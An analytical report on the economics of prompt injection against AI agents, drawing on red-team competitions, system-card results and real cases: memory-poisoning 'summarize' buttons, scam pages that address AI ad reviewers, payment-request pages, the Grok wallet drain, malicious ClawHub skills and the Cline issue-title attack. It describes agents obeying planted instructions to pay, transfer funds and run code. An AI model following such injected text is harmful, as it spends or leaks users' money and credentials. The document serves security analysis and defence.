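The competition's success rates are more useful for estimating the cost of developing an attack text than for estimating how often the finished text works. One attempt in 200 succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%), and about one in 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). If an attempt takes three minutes and the attacker's time is worth $20 an hour, each attempt costs $1, and a working attack costs about $200 against Claude Opus 4.5 and $12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even $200 is little to someone who can use the text on thousands of agents.

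The prize money suggests an even lower price, less than $5 per success. That is probably too low, since entrants may have competed partly for fun or reputation. A few skilled people also had a disproportionate effect on the results, and their time is presumably worth more than $20 an hour. Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts until the end, so entrants did not seem to be running out of ideas.

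The average price covers tasks that differ widely in difficulty. Entrants beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios, not counting four from a trial round, but beat Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13. A mass attacker can choose whichever harmful action is easiest to cause. Someone who wants a particular document from a particular company's agent has less choice, and may need one of the 24 actions that no entrant got from Claude Opus 4.5. Making models more robust may therefore raise costs more for targeted attackers than for mass attackers, though this prediction doesn't appear in any of these sources.

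In June 2026, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, discussed a public challenge to inject instructions into an email assistant running Claude Opus 4.6. All 6,000 attempts failed. If every attempt had the same chance of working, that chance was probably below one in 2,000. If each attempt took $1 worth of time, the entrants spent $6,000 worth of time without producing a working injection. Willison took the result as a sign that training models to resist injection is having an effect, but still advised against using an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated method might succeed.

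Skilled attackers can also sell their work legally. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, Gray Swan held further rounds of its competition up to August 2026, and Reflection and other developers are sponsoring a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on complete agent products. To hire the best entrants, a criminal has to pay more than these contests do, plus enough to make up for the risk of prison.

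### Which attacks worked twice

An injection is worth more if it works on other models and tasks. To test for this transfer, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two more.

Attacks that had beaten a robust model often worked on weaker ones. The 44 attacks in the sample that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. CAISI, which helped with the analysis, also highlights this one-way pattern.

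An attacker who plants text on a web page usually cannot know which models will read it. At the invented prices above, a text developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro costs $12 but may fail on the best-defended agents, while one developed against Claude Opus 4.5 costs $200 and works about half the time or better on nearly all the other models. If many agents visit the page, the $200 text is probably the better buy.

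Attackers could also reuse texts across tasks. One entrant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Only a few words or a sentence had to change from one scenario to the next, so the second attack took far less work than the first. But a mass attacker who plants one fixed text cannot adjust it for each agent, and must aim at an action that many agents can take.

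### What newer models resist

The competition tested models from 2025. Developers publish more recent results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, includes a test in which Gray Swan used 1,804 attacks from its later competitions, chosen because they had worked on several models. An attacker with one attempt at a task succeeded 0.1% of the time. The chance of at least one success was 0.7% with ten attempts and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, it was 9.2% against the most resistant model from another company and between 24% and 53% against most of the others.

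Those attacks were ready-made. Anthropic also reports harder tests, in which the attacker had prepared for the specific scenarios tested or used attacks that professionals had written for an older Claude model. The percentages below are the share of all attempts against Fable 5.1 that succeeded, and the brackets give the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once.

| Task | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
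|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 | 56.9% (38 of 40) | 12.8% (36 of 40) |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 2.6% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

The safeguards are separate programs that check what the agent reads and, in the browsing test, also what it is about to do. The attacker in the coding test was a Gray Swan program that improves its attacks by trial and error. An earlier version succeeded in 9.3% of attempts on the same 40 scenarios without the safeguards. Gray Swan trained the new version for longer and on more varied attacks, which raised the success rate against another model, Claude Opus 5, from 2.7% to 90.9%.

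Attackers can therefore raise their success rate against a model by spending more on development, so no single rate describes the model. Anthropic points out that real attackers seldom know the details of the target system and risk detection with each attempt, so few of them could prepare as thoroughly as this program did. The coding figures show what extensive preparation can achieve against a known target, while the 0.1% rate better indicates what happens when somebody copies an attack that worked elsewhere.

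In the coding test, all of the new program's successful attacks came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's system passes a request to Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5.1 when a filter judges that the request might involve hacking. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Users who choose an agent for its robust model may therefore sometimes get a different model.

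Other developers also report progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as significantly more robust to prompt injection than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures in the table are recent but not the newest, because Anthropic has since moved on to Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed that model's system card in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### Many copies of one victim

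Someone attacking AI agents can often pay for access to the same model, test a text in private, and plant it only once it works. A phisher can't practise on a copy of the accountant they want to fool, and fooling one accountant teaches them little about the next, who may be more suspicious or less busy.

Copies of a model share its weaknesses, so an attack that works on one copy can work on many others. Anthropic's claim that one email sent to a thousand inboxes "compromises every agent that summarizes it" is somewhat too strong. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the models they had originally beaten, in exactly the same scenario, many attacks did not work reliably, though the Claude and GPT models obeyed again at least half the time. Real agents also differ in their standing instructions, their tools and the other text they are reading, which should lower the rate further. Even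 so, an attack that works on a few hundred agents out of a thousand has a far higher success rate than most bulk email.

Agents that run the same model share weaknesses, so an attacker can justify spending more on a single text. If studying one accountant takes $50 worth of time, a fraudster would spend $50,000 to send tailored messages to 1,000 accountants. A text that costs $200 to develop and goes to 1,000 agents running the same model costs 20 cents per agent. Spending another $1,000 to improve the text raises that to only $1.20, and the improvement applies to every agent.

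Attackers targeting humans had to choose between reaching many people crudely and reaching a few well. This choice should matter less with agents. For-profit mass injections should eventually be carefully made, unlike most spam, because an attacker can spread the cost of careful work over every copy of the model. This is an inference, and the crude injections that researchers have found on the web don't yet support it.

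A developer can also repair a shared weakness in every copy at once. Gray Swan gives developers the attacks that beat their models, so they can train the next version to resist them. In the rerun, the attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This exaggerates the improvement, because the first figure includes attacks that entrants had developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Similarly, the browsing attacks in Anthropic's test, which attackers had developed against Claude Opus 4.7, still worked on Fable 5.1 in 2.6% of attempts, but never when the safeguards were on.

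An update can thus remove most of an attack text's value overnight, though not always all of it. People don't learn to spot a fake invoice that quickly, although a large email provider can start blocking the message that carries it. People who download a model and run it themselves benefit only after they install the new version, so old attack texts will probably stay useful longest against their agents.

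### Tools for rent

Some criminals now offer to develop prompt injections for others. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, describes advertisements on closed criminal forums for tools that generate them, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. Different tools put the instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Sellers are also preparing injections for malicious advertisements.

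Customers of the Blackhole exploit kit could see what share of visitors it infected, but no comparable figures are public for the injection tools. Proofpoint calls them experimental and doubts that an agent would even process the text that one of them had put in a PDF file. The advertisements don't show that anyone has bought a tool. Even sales wouldn't show that buyers make money, because the sellers earn their $150 whether or not the injections work.

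The low price is weak evidence of whether the tool works. A seller whose tool brought in thousands of dollars a month might be expected to use it and keep the money. But the people behind Blackhole rented out a tool that did work, perhaps because renting it out is less trouble and less risky than stealing. A subscription does make sense for a product that developers keep breaking, since buyers need new texts after every update more than any one text.

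Proofpoint sells protection against such attacks and benefits when companies worry about them. Even so, it reports that it has not seen criminals shift their daily work toward AI systems as much as many security managers expected. It says most reporting on prompt injection comes from researchers and from speculation about what attackers might do, not from observed attacks. It speculates that criminals have too little incentive to change their methods while attacking people still works so well.

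This explanation fits the economics, because an injection tool that makes a small profit is a bad investment for a gang that would earn more from fake invoices in the same hours. The first buyers should therefore be people who can add injections at almost no extra cost, such as phishers already sending the email, or people who cannot do the older frauds well. Proofpoint expects more criminals to switch to injection as the number of AI applications they can attack grows.

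### Breaking even on $150 a month

The advertised price allows a rough calculation of how many agents a subscriber would have to reach. The profit from a month of planting injections is

profit = N · r · s · m · G − C

Here N is the number of agent visits, r is the share of those agents with the access that the attack requires, and s is the success rate. The share of successes that the attacker manages to turn into money is m, the gain from each of these is G, and C is the cost. Setting the profit to zero gives the break-even volume:

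N = C / (r · s · m · G)

Suppose that 1% of visiting agents have the necessary access, 1% of those follow the injected instructions, and the attacker can monetise 10% of the successes at $100 each. A visit is then worth a tenth of a cent on average, so the attacker needs 150,000 visits a month to cover the $150 subscription. Of those 150,000 agents, 1,500 have the access, 15 follow the instructions, and one or two earn the attacker money.

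Only the $150 figure comes from a source. The 1% success rate is within the range that the tests found, but those tests measured different things under different conditions. r, m and G are assumptions because no published figures exist for them.

The break-even volume depends heavily on the success rate. If only one agent in 1,000 with the necessary access obeys, about the rate for ready-made attacks on Fable 5.1, the attacker needs 1.5 million visits a month. If one in ten obeys, 15,000 are enough. A tenfold change in r, m or G has the same effect, so keeping all the money instead of a tenth of it helps a thief as much as writing texts that work ten times as often. Errors in the estimates also multiply. If r, s and m are each three times too high, the break-even volume is about 4 million visits a month, and if each is three times too low, it is about 5,600.

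Multiplying r by s also assumes that agents with valuable access are as easy to fool as the rest. Companies may well give their most valuable access to their best-defended agents, in which case the attacker needs more visits than the formula gives.

Because copies of a model fail together, few attackers would get the average result. If only one text in 50 works, but it works on half of the agents with the necessary access, the average success rate is still 1%. Out of 50 attackers who each rent a tool and reach 150,000 agents, 49 lose their $150 and one takes in $7,500. An attacker who tests the texts first can discard the 49 that fail and plant only the one that works. The success rate in the formula therefore depends partly on how well the attacker can test.

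Reaching 150,000 agents is probably harder than writing the text. If a million agents each opened 50 random pages a day, an attacker who owned every injected page that Khodayari and colleagues counted would get only about 12,000 visits a month, far below the break-even volume. To profit, an attacker has to put the text on pages that agents visit much more often than average, or send it to the agents directly.

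The formula assumes that extra visits are free, as they are for a comment on a busy page, but an advertiser pays for them. At $3 per thousand views, each visit costs 0.3 cents, three times what it is worth in this example, so the attacker loses money even if every viewer is an agent. An agent visit was worth 50 cents in the earlier advertising example only because we assumed that every agent had the necessary access and that every successful injection made money. Email is cheaper than advertising. At the $80 per million messages that spammers for hire charged in 2008, sending is profitable only if agents read at least 8% of the messages, before counting the subscription. So little of Storm's spam got through that an attacker who pays for delivery would struggle to reach 8%.

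An attacker also has to recover the cost of developing a text before it stops working. One who skips the subscription and spends $200 worth of time on the text needs 200,000 agent visits to break even at a tenth of a cent per visit. On a page with 1,000 agent visits a day, that takes 200 days. A new model could stop the text working sooner, and Anthropic went from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 in about two months. With 10,000 visits a day, the attacker would break even in less than three weeks.

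## Injection for money: self-promotion, scam adverts and payment requests

In the break-even formula, m is the share of successes that the attacker turns into money. It depends heavily on the attacker. A shop that wins a customer through planted text gets paid like any other shop, so its m is close to one. A thief who makes a stranger's agent send money may lose it when the stranger complains. So far people have tried to profit from injected text by promoting their own businesses, getting scam advertisements past AI reviewers, and asking agents to pay them.

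### Buttons that plant a preference

Many websites have a button that offers to summarise the page by opening the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that some companies add a second request, asking the assistant to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot can store facts about a user between conversations, so one click may bias the advice the user gets weeks later. Microsoft calls the practice "AI recommendation poisoning".

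Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic. They found 50 different texts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. One of the companies sold security products. The most aggressive texts put whole passages of marketing copy into the assistant's memory.

All 31 were real businesses, not hackers or scammers. But Microsoft was counting promotional texts, so we can infer little from this about how many criminals use similar links for other purposes.

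The companies did not need much skill. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools, including CiteMET, a software package that supplies ready-made code for the buttons. Website plugins do the same job. Their makers advertise them as a way to get cited more often by AI.

These buttons are a borderline case of prompt injection. The company writes the text, but it reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it. Developers train models to give a user's requests priority over the contents of a web page, so an assistant should be more likely to follow this text than text planted on a page. However, the company has to get somebody to click the button first.

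Microsoft did not report how many people clicked or how often an assistant stored the preference. It said results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behavior people had reported earlier. The study is therefore good evidence that companies are trying this, but it does not show that they earn anything from it.

### Why an ordinary firm has it easy

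Suppose, with invented numbers, that one click in 50 comes from a person who will later ask the assistant about the kind of product the company sells. The assistant favors the company in one in ten of those cases, and one in 20 of those answers leads to a sale the company would not otherwise have made. That is one sale per 10,000 clicks. If a sale brings $100 of profit, a click is worth one cent, and $50 of work on the button pays for itself after 5,000 clicks. A company that makes $10,000 of profit on each contract needs only 50 clicks. Microsoft gives a fictional example of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider on an assistant's advice.

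The customer then decides to pay, the money goes to the company's existing merchant account, and the company delivers the product. The company needs no stolen password or money mule, and the customer has no obvious reason to ask for a refund. Storm's pharmacy also had willing customers, but sellers of that kind depended on a handful of banks, while an event planner or a software company can use almost any bank.

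Customers can still end up with a worse product or bad medical advice. Microsoft also notes that many of these sites host public comments. An assistant that has learned to trust a site may also trust the comments, so a scammer could benefit from the company's button without paying for it.

Self-promotion may become less profitable as more companies try it. Florêncio and Herley called password theft a bad business partly because anyone can enter it and copy what works, which drives down the average return. They were not writing about AI, but the same reasoning should apply to self-promotion. If five accounting programs all get an assistant to remember them as the best, none gains much over the others.

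Companies also plant promotional text on ordinary web pages. Khodayari and colleagues found 1,040 injections promoting a product or other content, on only 35 hosts. Google saw an elaborate one apparently written by an automated tool for improving search rankings. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani of the security company Forcepoint describes a blog with planted instructions for AI systems to credit its author by name and suggest getting in touch about consulting. Sewani classifies this as an attack, but many site owners would probably see it as marketing.

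### Promotion for a fake

Criminals can use the same method to promote a fraudulent site. In July 2026 Zscaler described a site that impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its operators had planted text on it to tell AI systems that the site was official and should rank first in searches for DeBank.

Zscaler tested the page on 26 models. No model accepted the fake when the researchers also supplied the real DeBank site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 judged the fake legitimate when it read it alongside other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it read the fake alone. An agent that searches for DeBank will usually find the real site too, so this attack should work best against services with few pages about them.

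The fake site contained nothing about payments. Even if an assistant recommended it, its builder still had to get something valuable from visitors and turn it into money. A fraudster who uses promotion can therefore attract visitors as cheaply as an honest company can, but can't get paid as easily.

### One reviewer, thousands of victims

In December 2025 Unit 42 reported a scam page that used prompt injection to try to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements. The page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments, and included text addressed to the AI system instructing it to approve the page. Unit 42 believed this was the first reported real-world case of its kind.

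The scam's victims are people, and the only AI system involved is the reviewer. One success against it is therefore worth far more than one against a single user's agent. Suppose an approved advertisement gets a million views at $3 per thousand, and one viewer in 10,000 pays $50 for glasses that never arrive. The scammer takes in $5,000 and spends $3,000 on views, for a profit of $2,000. If the planted text has a 1% chance of getting the advertisement approved, each submission is worth $20 on average. In the earlier example of a thief renting an injection tool, a visit from an ordinary agent was worth a tenth of a cent, or 20,000 times less.

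When so much depends on one reader, it makes sense to try many methods. The page contained 24 separate injection attempts, whereas about three-quarters of the pages in Unit 42's data had only one. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance, the 24 together would succeed about 21% of the time. The real gain is probably much smaller, because the same model reads all of them and a page full of odd instructions is easier to recognise. But the extra attempts take almost no effort to add. The author had labelled them by method in the page's code, which suggests someone working through a list without knowing which method would fool the reviewer.

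Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a reviewer in actual use. It is unknown whether this one worked, and scammers have other ways to get an advertisement approved.

If the advertisement runs, the scammer can collect money more easily than a password thief, because the customers make the payments themselves. But customers can dispute the charge when the glasses don't arrive, and the shop needs a merchant account that stays open despite their complaints. The injection only helps the scammer get the advertisement seen.

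### Pages that ask agents to pay

Other pages are designed to get money from the agent itself. Unit 42 described several in March 2026, Forcepoint in April and Zscaler in July. Their reports overlap, since Unit 42 and Forcepoint found the same page with a request for $5,000, and a page selling running shoes in Unit 42's report belongs to the campaign that Zscaler described. Without the duplicates, the three companies found about 15 sites, apparently run by five operators.

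| Site | What the agent should pay for | Amount | Payment method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake software documentation and nine related sites | Licence keys, running shoes, market analyses and other items | $3 for a key, $45 for shoes | Card or cryptocurrency |
| Two sites with similar names | Nothing | $5,000 | PayPal |
| Site offering 3D models | Donation | Not given | Stripe |
| Site found only by Forcepoint | Donation | Not given | Stripe |
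| Site of an AI service | Paid subscription | Not given | Not given |

Stripe is a company that processes card payments for websites.

Several of these look more like self-promotion taken too far than organised crime. The AI service tried to get agents to subscribe to its own paid plan, and two sites sought donations. Sewani regards the $5,000 request as an attack ready for immediate use, because it specifies the amount and every step of the payment. It could also be a prank, since few people would let an agent spend $5,000 unsupervised, and PayPal is a poor way for a thief to collect money that victims will try to recover.

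The campaign with ten sites is the most businesslike. Its operator had a separate GitHub repository linked to each site. One site posed as the documentation for a Python library and used search-engine tricks to attract agents looking for help with it. The planted text described a $3 payment as a routine step that would fix an error. An agent that paid, either by card or with about 0.0012 ether (a cryptocurrency), would receive a fake licence key. Human visitors saw the same payment options, so the operator could also earn money from developers without an agent.

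Zscaler gave an agent a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, then tested it with 26 models in an environment with no real money. Two versions of Meta's Llama paid, as did Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Zscaler calls this measurable real-world impact, which is too strong a claim for a test under these conditions. The test does show that the injected text works on some models that people have used in real products.

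There is no good evidence that an agent has ever paid any of these sites. The cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page requested, and Zscaler suspects that the operator had used it in earlier attacks. Neither Unit 42 nor Forcepoint reported any payments.

### Three dollars at a time

SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* quotes Amit Banker of Zscaler, who suspects that the operator chose amounts of $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. The $3 price of the keys is in that range, but the shoes cost $45.

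Florêncio and Herley considered a similar plan for stolen bank passwords and thought it would fail. A thief needs 1,000 transfers of $10 to take $10,000. If each transfer has a chance p of being noticed, the chance that all 1,000 go unnoticed is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which exceeds one half only if p is below 0.07%. With transfers of $3, the thief needs 3,334 and p must be below about 0.02%.

The calculation assumes that the scheme ends the first time somebody notices. That is roughly right for a thief who keeps drawing on the same account, but less accurate for a page that takes $3 from each of thousands of strangers. Most people will not spend an hour disputing $3, and the fake key may convince them, or at least their agents, that they bought something. If they paid in cryptocurrency, a complaint does not reverse the payments already made.

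Another drawback of small payments is that the attacker needs many of them. If one visiting agent in 100 can make payments, and 15% of those obey (about the share of models that paid in Zscaler's test), each visit earns the attacker 0.45 cents on average. Collecting $10,000 would take about 2.2 million agent visits, which a page about a little-known Python library is unlikely to get.

### Who can take the money back

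Florêncio and Herley argue that US banks make sure they can reverse any transfer that needs only a password, because they have to refund consumers for unauthorised transfers. Banks often manage to reverse transfers even when the victim is a business. When thieves took $2 million from one title company, the banks reversed $1.8 million of it.

A payment made by an agent may not count as unauthorised. Consumers' losses from unauthorised credit card payments are typically limited to $50, according to *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. But *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an article by the law firm Goodwin on Mondaq, explains that if consumers give an agent their credentials to make payments, US law on electronic transfers presumes that they authorised what it does, even when it goes beyond what they wanted. Credit card rules leave more room to object, since a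 cardholder can dispute charges for goods that never arrived or were not as agreed.

Neither article is about prompt injection, and nobody seems to have settled how the presumption applies to an agent that an attacker has hijacked. The Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Representative Bill Foster expressed concern about whether the law was ready for agents' payments to go wrong. If courts treat these payments as authorised, an attacker who hijacks an agent could keep money that a password thief would have to give back, which would weaken the bottleneck that has protected bank customers.

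Refunding every such payment would invite fraud. Florêncio and Herley point out that if banks refunded transfers they could not reverse, customers could send money to themselves and claim that a thief had done it. An agent would make this easier, because a dishonest user could plant text on a web page, let their own agent obey it, and show the bank a real injection as proof. Banks will therefore probably insist on human approval or reversible payments. This is an inference from Florêncio and Herley's argument, and no bank has announced such a policy.

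Cryptocurrency avoids the refund problem, and an attacker has demonstrably used prompt injection to take real money in this form. According to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), in May 2026 an attacker used a message on the social network X to make two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, transfer 3 billion DRB tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* explains that Bankr, a cryptocurrency service, had created the wallet automatically and that Grok's X account controlled it. The attacker first sent the wallet a digital collectible that enabled transfers, then got Grok to authorise one.

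This was a targeted attack. The attacker had found one badly protected wallet holding a lot of money and prepared a method for it. Nobody could reverse the transfer, yet about 80% of the money came back, and the rest was in dispute. AMBCrypto attributes the return to public pressure but warns that nobody had fully verified the details. According to *Phishing and Money Mules*, a mule also makes the payment untraceable. Cryptocurrency may not do that for an attacker who acts in public on X.

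### Does the pattern fit the prediction?

If collecting money limits attackers more than fooling agents does, self-promotion should be common and payment requests rare, and the evidence broadly fits this. Microsoft found 31 companies promoting themselves in links from two months of email, while three security companies found about five operators asking agents for money. Khodayari and colleagues found too few payment requests, if any, to give them their own category.

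However, promotion may just be easier to find. A company that promotes itself has to name itself, and it usually leaves the text up for months where anyone can read it, while a thief can show a page only to certain agents and take it down after a week. But Unit 42 and Forcepoint were looking specifically for malicious pages, which should have helped them find payment requests, and they found only a few.

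Promotion is also much less risky than theft. CSO Online's *Companies are using 'Summarize with AI' to manipulate enterprise chatbots* (2026) calls Microsoft's example "currently legal". That is a journalist's description, not a court's, but a marketing department is unlikely to fear criminal charges for using such a button. Millions of businesses want more customers, and far fewer people are willing to steal. Promotion could therefore be more common than theft even if thieves could easily collect the money.

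The legal and monetisation explanations are hard to separate because both predict many promoters and few thieves. A company can easily receive card payments because it trades under its own name, which a thief avoids doing because the police could use the name to find them.

A lack of suitable agents would produce the same pattern. Any assistant that gives advice can recommend a product, but only an agent with a card or wallet can pay for one, and such agents were scarce in 2025. If this scarcity is the main reason, payment requests should multiply as more people let agents spend money. If the main obstacle is monetisation, they should increase much more slowly, except where payments are irreversible.

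Comparing thieves with each other would be more informative, since they have all accepted the legal risk. The prediction is that thieves who worry about refunds will ask for cryptocurrency. But of the five operators, only the one with ten sites is known to have offered it, and three relied on Stripe or PayPal. If the operators were serious criminals, this counts against the prediction. More likely, most of them were site owners and pranksters who had not thought about how they would keep the money.

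## The ClawHub and Cline incidents: one planted instruction, many agents

An attacker who sets up a page to get money from agents has to wait for an agent to open it. Attackers can avoid the wait by planting instructions or code in something that agents install. Programmers have long built software from shared packages, which they download from public collections and often update automatically. Agents now have a similar add-on called a skill, a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, for doing a job such as summarising videos or tracking share prices.

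OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, gets its skills from a public store named ClawHub. As in other mass attacks, uploading a malicious skill costs the same whether ten people install it or ten thousand. The agents that install it are often worth much more to an attacker than the average visitor to a web page, because users connect them to their email, calendars and messages. According to Lakera's *The Agent Skill Ecosystem*, skills run with full privileges on the user's machine and are not isolated from the rest of it. *ClawdPwned*, a study of malicious skills, lists credit card numbers and cryptocurrency wallet credentials among the things a skill could steal.

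This access greatly lowers the break-even volume. The attacker who rented an injection tool for $150 needed 150,000 agent visits, partly because only 1% of the agents had the necessary access and only 1% of those obeyed. Suppose instead that half of the agents that install a skill have something worth stealing, one in ten of those obeys the harmful instructions, and the attacker still turns a tenth of the successes into $100 each. Each installation is then worth an average of 50 cents, so 300 of them cover the $150. These shares are invented, but 300 installations is a modest number for a public store. In June, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reported the security company AIR's claim that a single harmless skill it published as a test had reached 26,000 agents.

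### ClawHavoc

Oren Yomtov of the security company Koi had set up an OpenClaw agent to help with research. According to Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), a post narrated by the agent, the agent was the first to ask what was in the skills it was installing. Yomtov agreed to investigate, and they audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, about one in eight. Of these, 335 used nearly identical methods and seemed to belong to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. By February 16, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones.

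Anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub. VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that by February 5 researchers had traced 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. That total is higher than Koi's later one, so the researchers must have counted differently. Either way, a few accounts did most of the uploading, as with spam.

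The attackers chose disguises that would attract people with something to steal. More than a third of the 335 skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, such as wallet trackers, and another 34 as trading tools for Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Others promised to connect the agent to Gmail and Google's other office programs. To reach a wider audience, the attackers also published 57 skills for YouTube and 29 with names similar to that of ClawHub's own software, to catch people who mistyped the name.

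Each skill's documentation listed another program as a prerequisite, but that program was malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which steals files, browser data, saved passwords, and the credentials for more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Its makers rent it to other criminals for $500 to $1,000 a month.

Lakera found 44 ClawHavoc skills with a total of at least 12,559 downloads, or about 285 each. At the same average, all 335 skills would have had about 96,000 downloads. Some of those were probably by security researchers or by people who never followed the directions, so suppose that one download in 20 infected a computer. The attackers would then have had about 4,800 machines. At 18 cents each, the highest price that pay-per-install services charged in 2011, these would have sold for about $860, which might not have covered a month's rent for the malware. Emptying a single wallet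 that held $10,000 would have brought in more than ten times as much, so the emphasis on cryptocurrency makes economic sense.

### Injected instructions and ordinary malware

ClawHavoc may not have been prompt injection. Koi describes directions that a person reads and follows, while Unit 42 describes them as instructing the agent to fetch and run the program. The same text could work on either, but it is prompt injection only if the agent obeys it; if a person does, it is ordinary social engineering with an AI product as the bait. Neither company reported how many infections happened each way.

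In both cases, ordinary malware did the stealing. The six malicious skills outside the main campaign also relied on ordinary malware. Three offered a different fake program, two contained code that gave the attacker remote control of the computer, and one, disguised as a weather tool, sent the agent's stored credentials to the attacker. Once a skill contains such code, training the model to resist planted text helps little, because the code runs whenever the agent uses the skill.

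Even when a skill contains only text, resistance to injection may help less than it does on the web. Developers can train a model to distrust instructions on a stranger's page, but people install a skill so that the agent will follow its instructions. The agent would have to notice that one of those instructions is harmful. Success rates from tests with web pages and emails therefore probably don't predict well what an agent will do with a skill, though none of these sources measured the difference.

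Unit 42 examined ClawHub from February to May 2026 and described two skills that tried to make money purely by directing agents. One posed as an adviser on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges for people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It had the agent fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server and always recommend them through the publisher's affiliate links, which pay a commission for each customer referred. The publisher could change the list at any time without uploading a new version of the skill, and so redirect all the agents using it at once.

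This scheme has the same advantage as the buttons that plant a preference in an assistant's memory. A real company pays the commission, so the publisher needs no money mule, and the user may never notice a loss.

The other skill had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet to launch a new token. The operator would buy first, at the lowest price, and could sell once outsiders mistook the agents' coordinated activity for real demand. This is an old market fraud, with agents replacing the crowd of apparent buyers. Unit 42 says that the creators of both skills used them for financial gain, but gives no earnings for either.

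### What the store changed

After the first reports in February, ClawHub began checking skills with VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs, and with its own code analyser, ClawScan. It blocks downloads of skills it judges malicious. It also looks for signs of injected instructions, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026). In June, ClawHub added NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector. Its findings are advisory and ClawScan's result is final, according to IT Brief UK.

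OpenClaw published ClawScan's results for 67,453 skills. The scanner flagged 206 as malicious, or 0.3%, compared with the 12% that Koi had found in early February. The store probably became much safer, but the two percentages are not directly comparable because ClawScan counts only what it can detect. It also labelled 25,504 skills suspicious, more than a third of the total.

The scanners often disagreed. SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills, nearly half, but these included only 14 of the 206 that ClawScan judged malicious. By ClawScan's judgments, a skill that SkillSpector flagged was about one-thirteenth as likely to be malicious as one it passed. This result is plausible because many honest skills need broad access to a computer and so look risky. The store has much the same difficulty as Herley's targeted attacker, since honest skills share the traits that might identify the rare malicious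 ones.

VirusTotal did much better, flagging 150 of the 206. But it is designed to find malware, and a skill that only tells an agent which bank to recommend contains none. If stores get good at blocking malicious code, profit-seekers have a reason to switch to biased advice, which is harder to tell from ordinary marketing. This is an inference from what the scanners can detect and does not appear in any of these sources.

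Some malware also got past the new checks. Unit 42 found five harmful skills that were still available, including the two schemes above. The security company JFrog had publicly described one of the others in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. Another, published on May 17, reused ClawHavoc's method with a new server and different malware. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. Tencent had already found in April that new malicious skills were replacing the ones the store removed. To replace a removed skill, an attacker only has to open another account and upload a slightly altered copy.

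The number of skills also makes checking harder. Signals Corps, where Andrews works, scanned 81,535 ClawHub skills in September 2026, about 29 times as many as Koi had audited in February. A few researchers can no longer read every skill in the store, so its safety depends on the kind of automated judgements that the scanners disagreed on.

### The tampered Cline release

The Cline incident began with a prompt injection against one carefully chosen agent. Cline is an AI agent for programmers, and its developers distribute one version through npm, a public collection of software packages. In early 2026 the project also used an automated assistant to read and sort new GitHub issues. On February 9, after getting no response from the project, the researcher Adnan Khan publicly explained how an attacker could use this assistant to tamper with Cline's releases. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy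 an Agent* (2026) traces the attack that followed to one GitHub issue whose title contained instructions for the assistant.

The assistant followed the instruction and ran the attacker's code. The attacker's goal was to get the token, a kind of password, that Cline's developers used to publish on npm. That token belonged to a separate process, which built the project's nightly releases. But the two processes shared some stored files, so an attacker who controlled the assistant could tamper with those files and steal the token from the release process (Willison, 2026).

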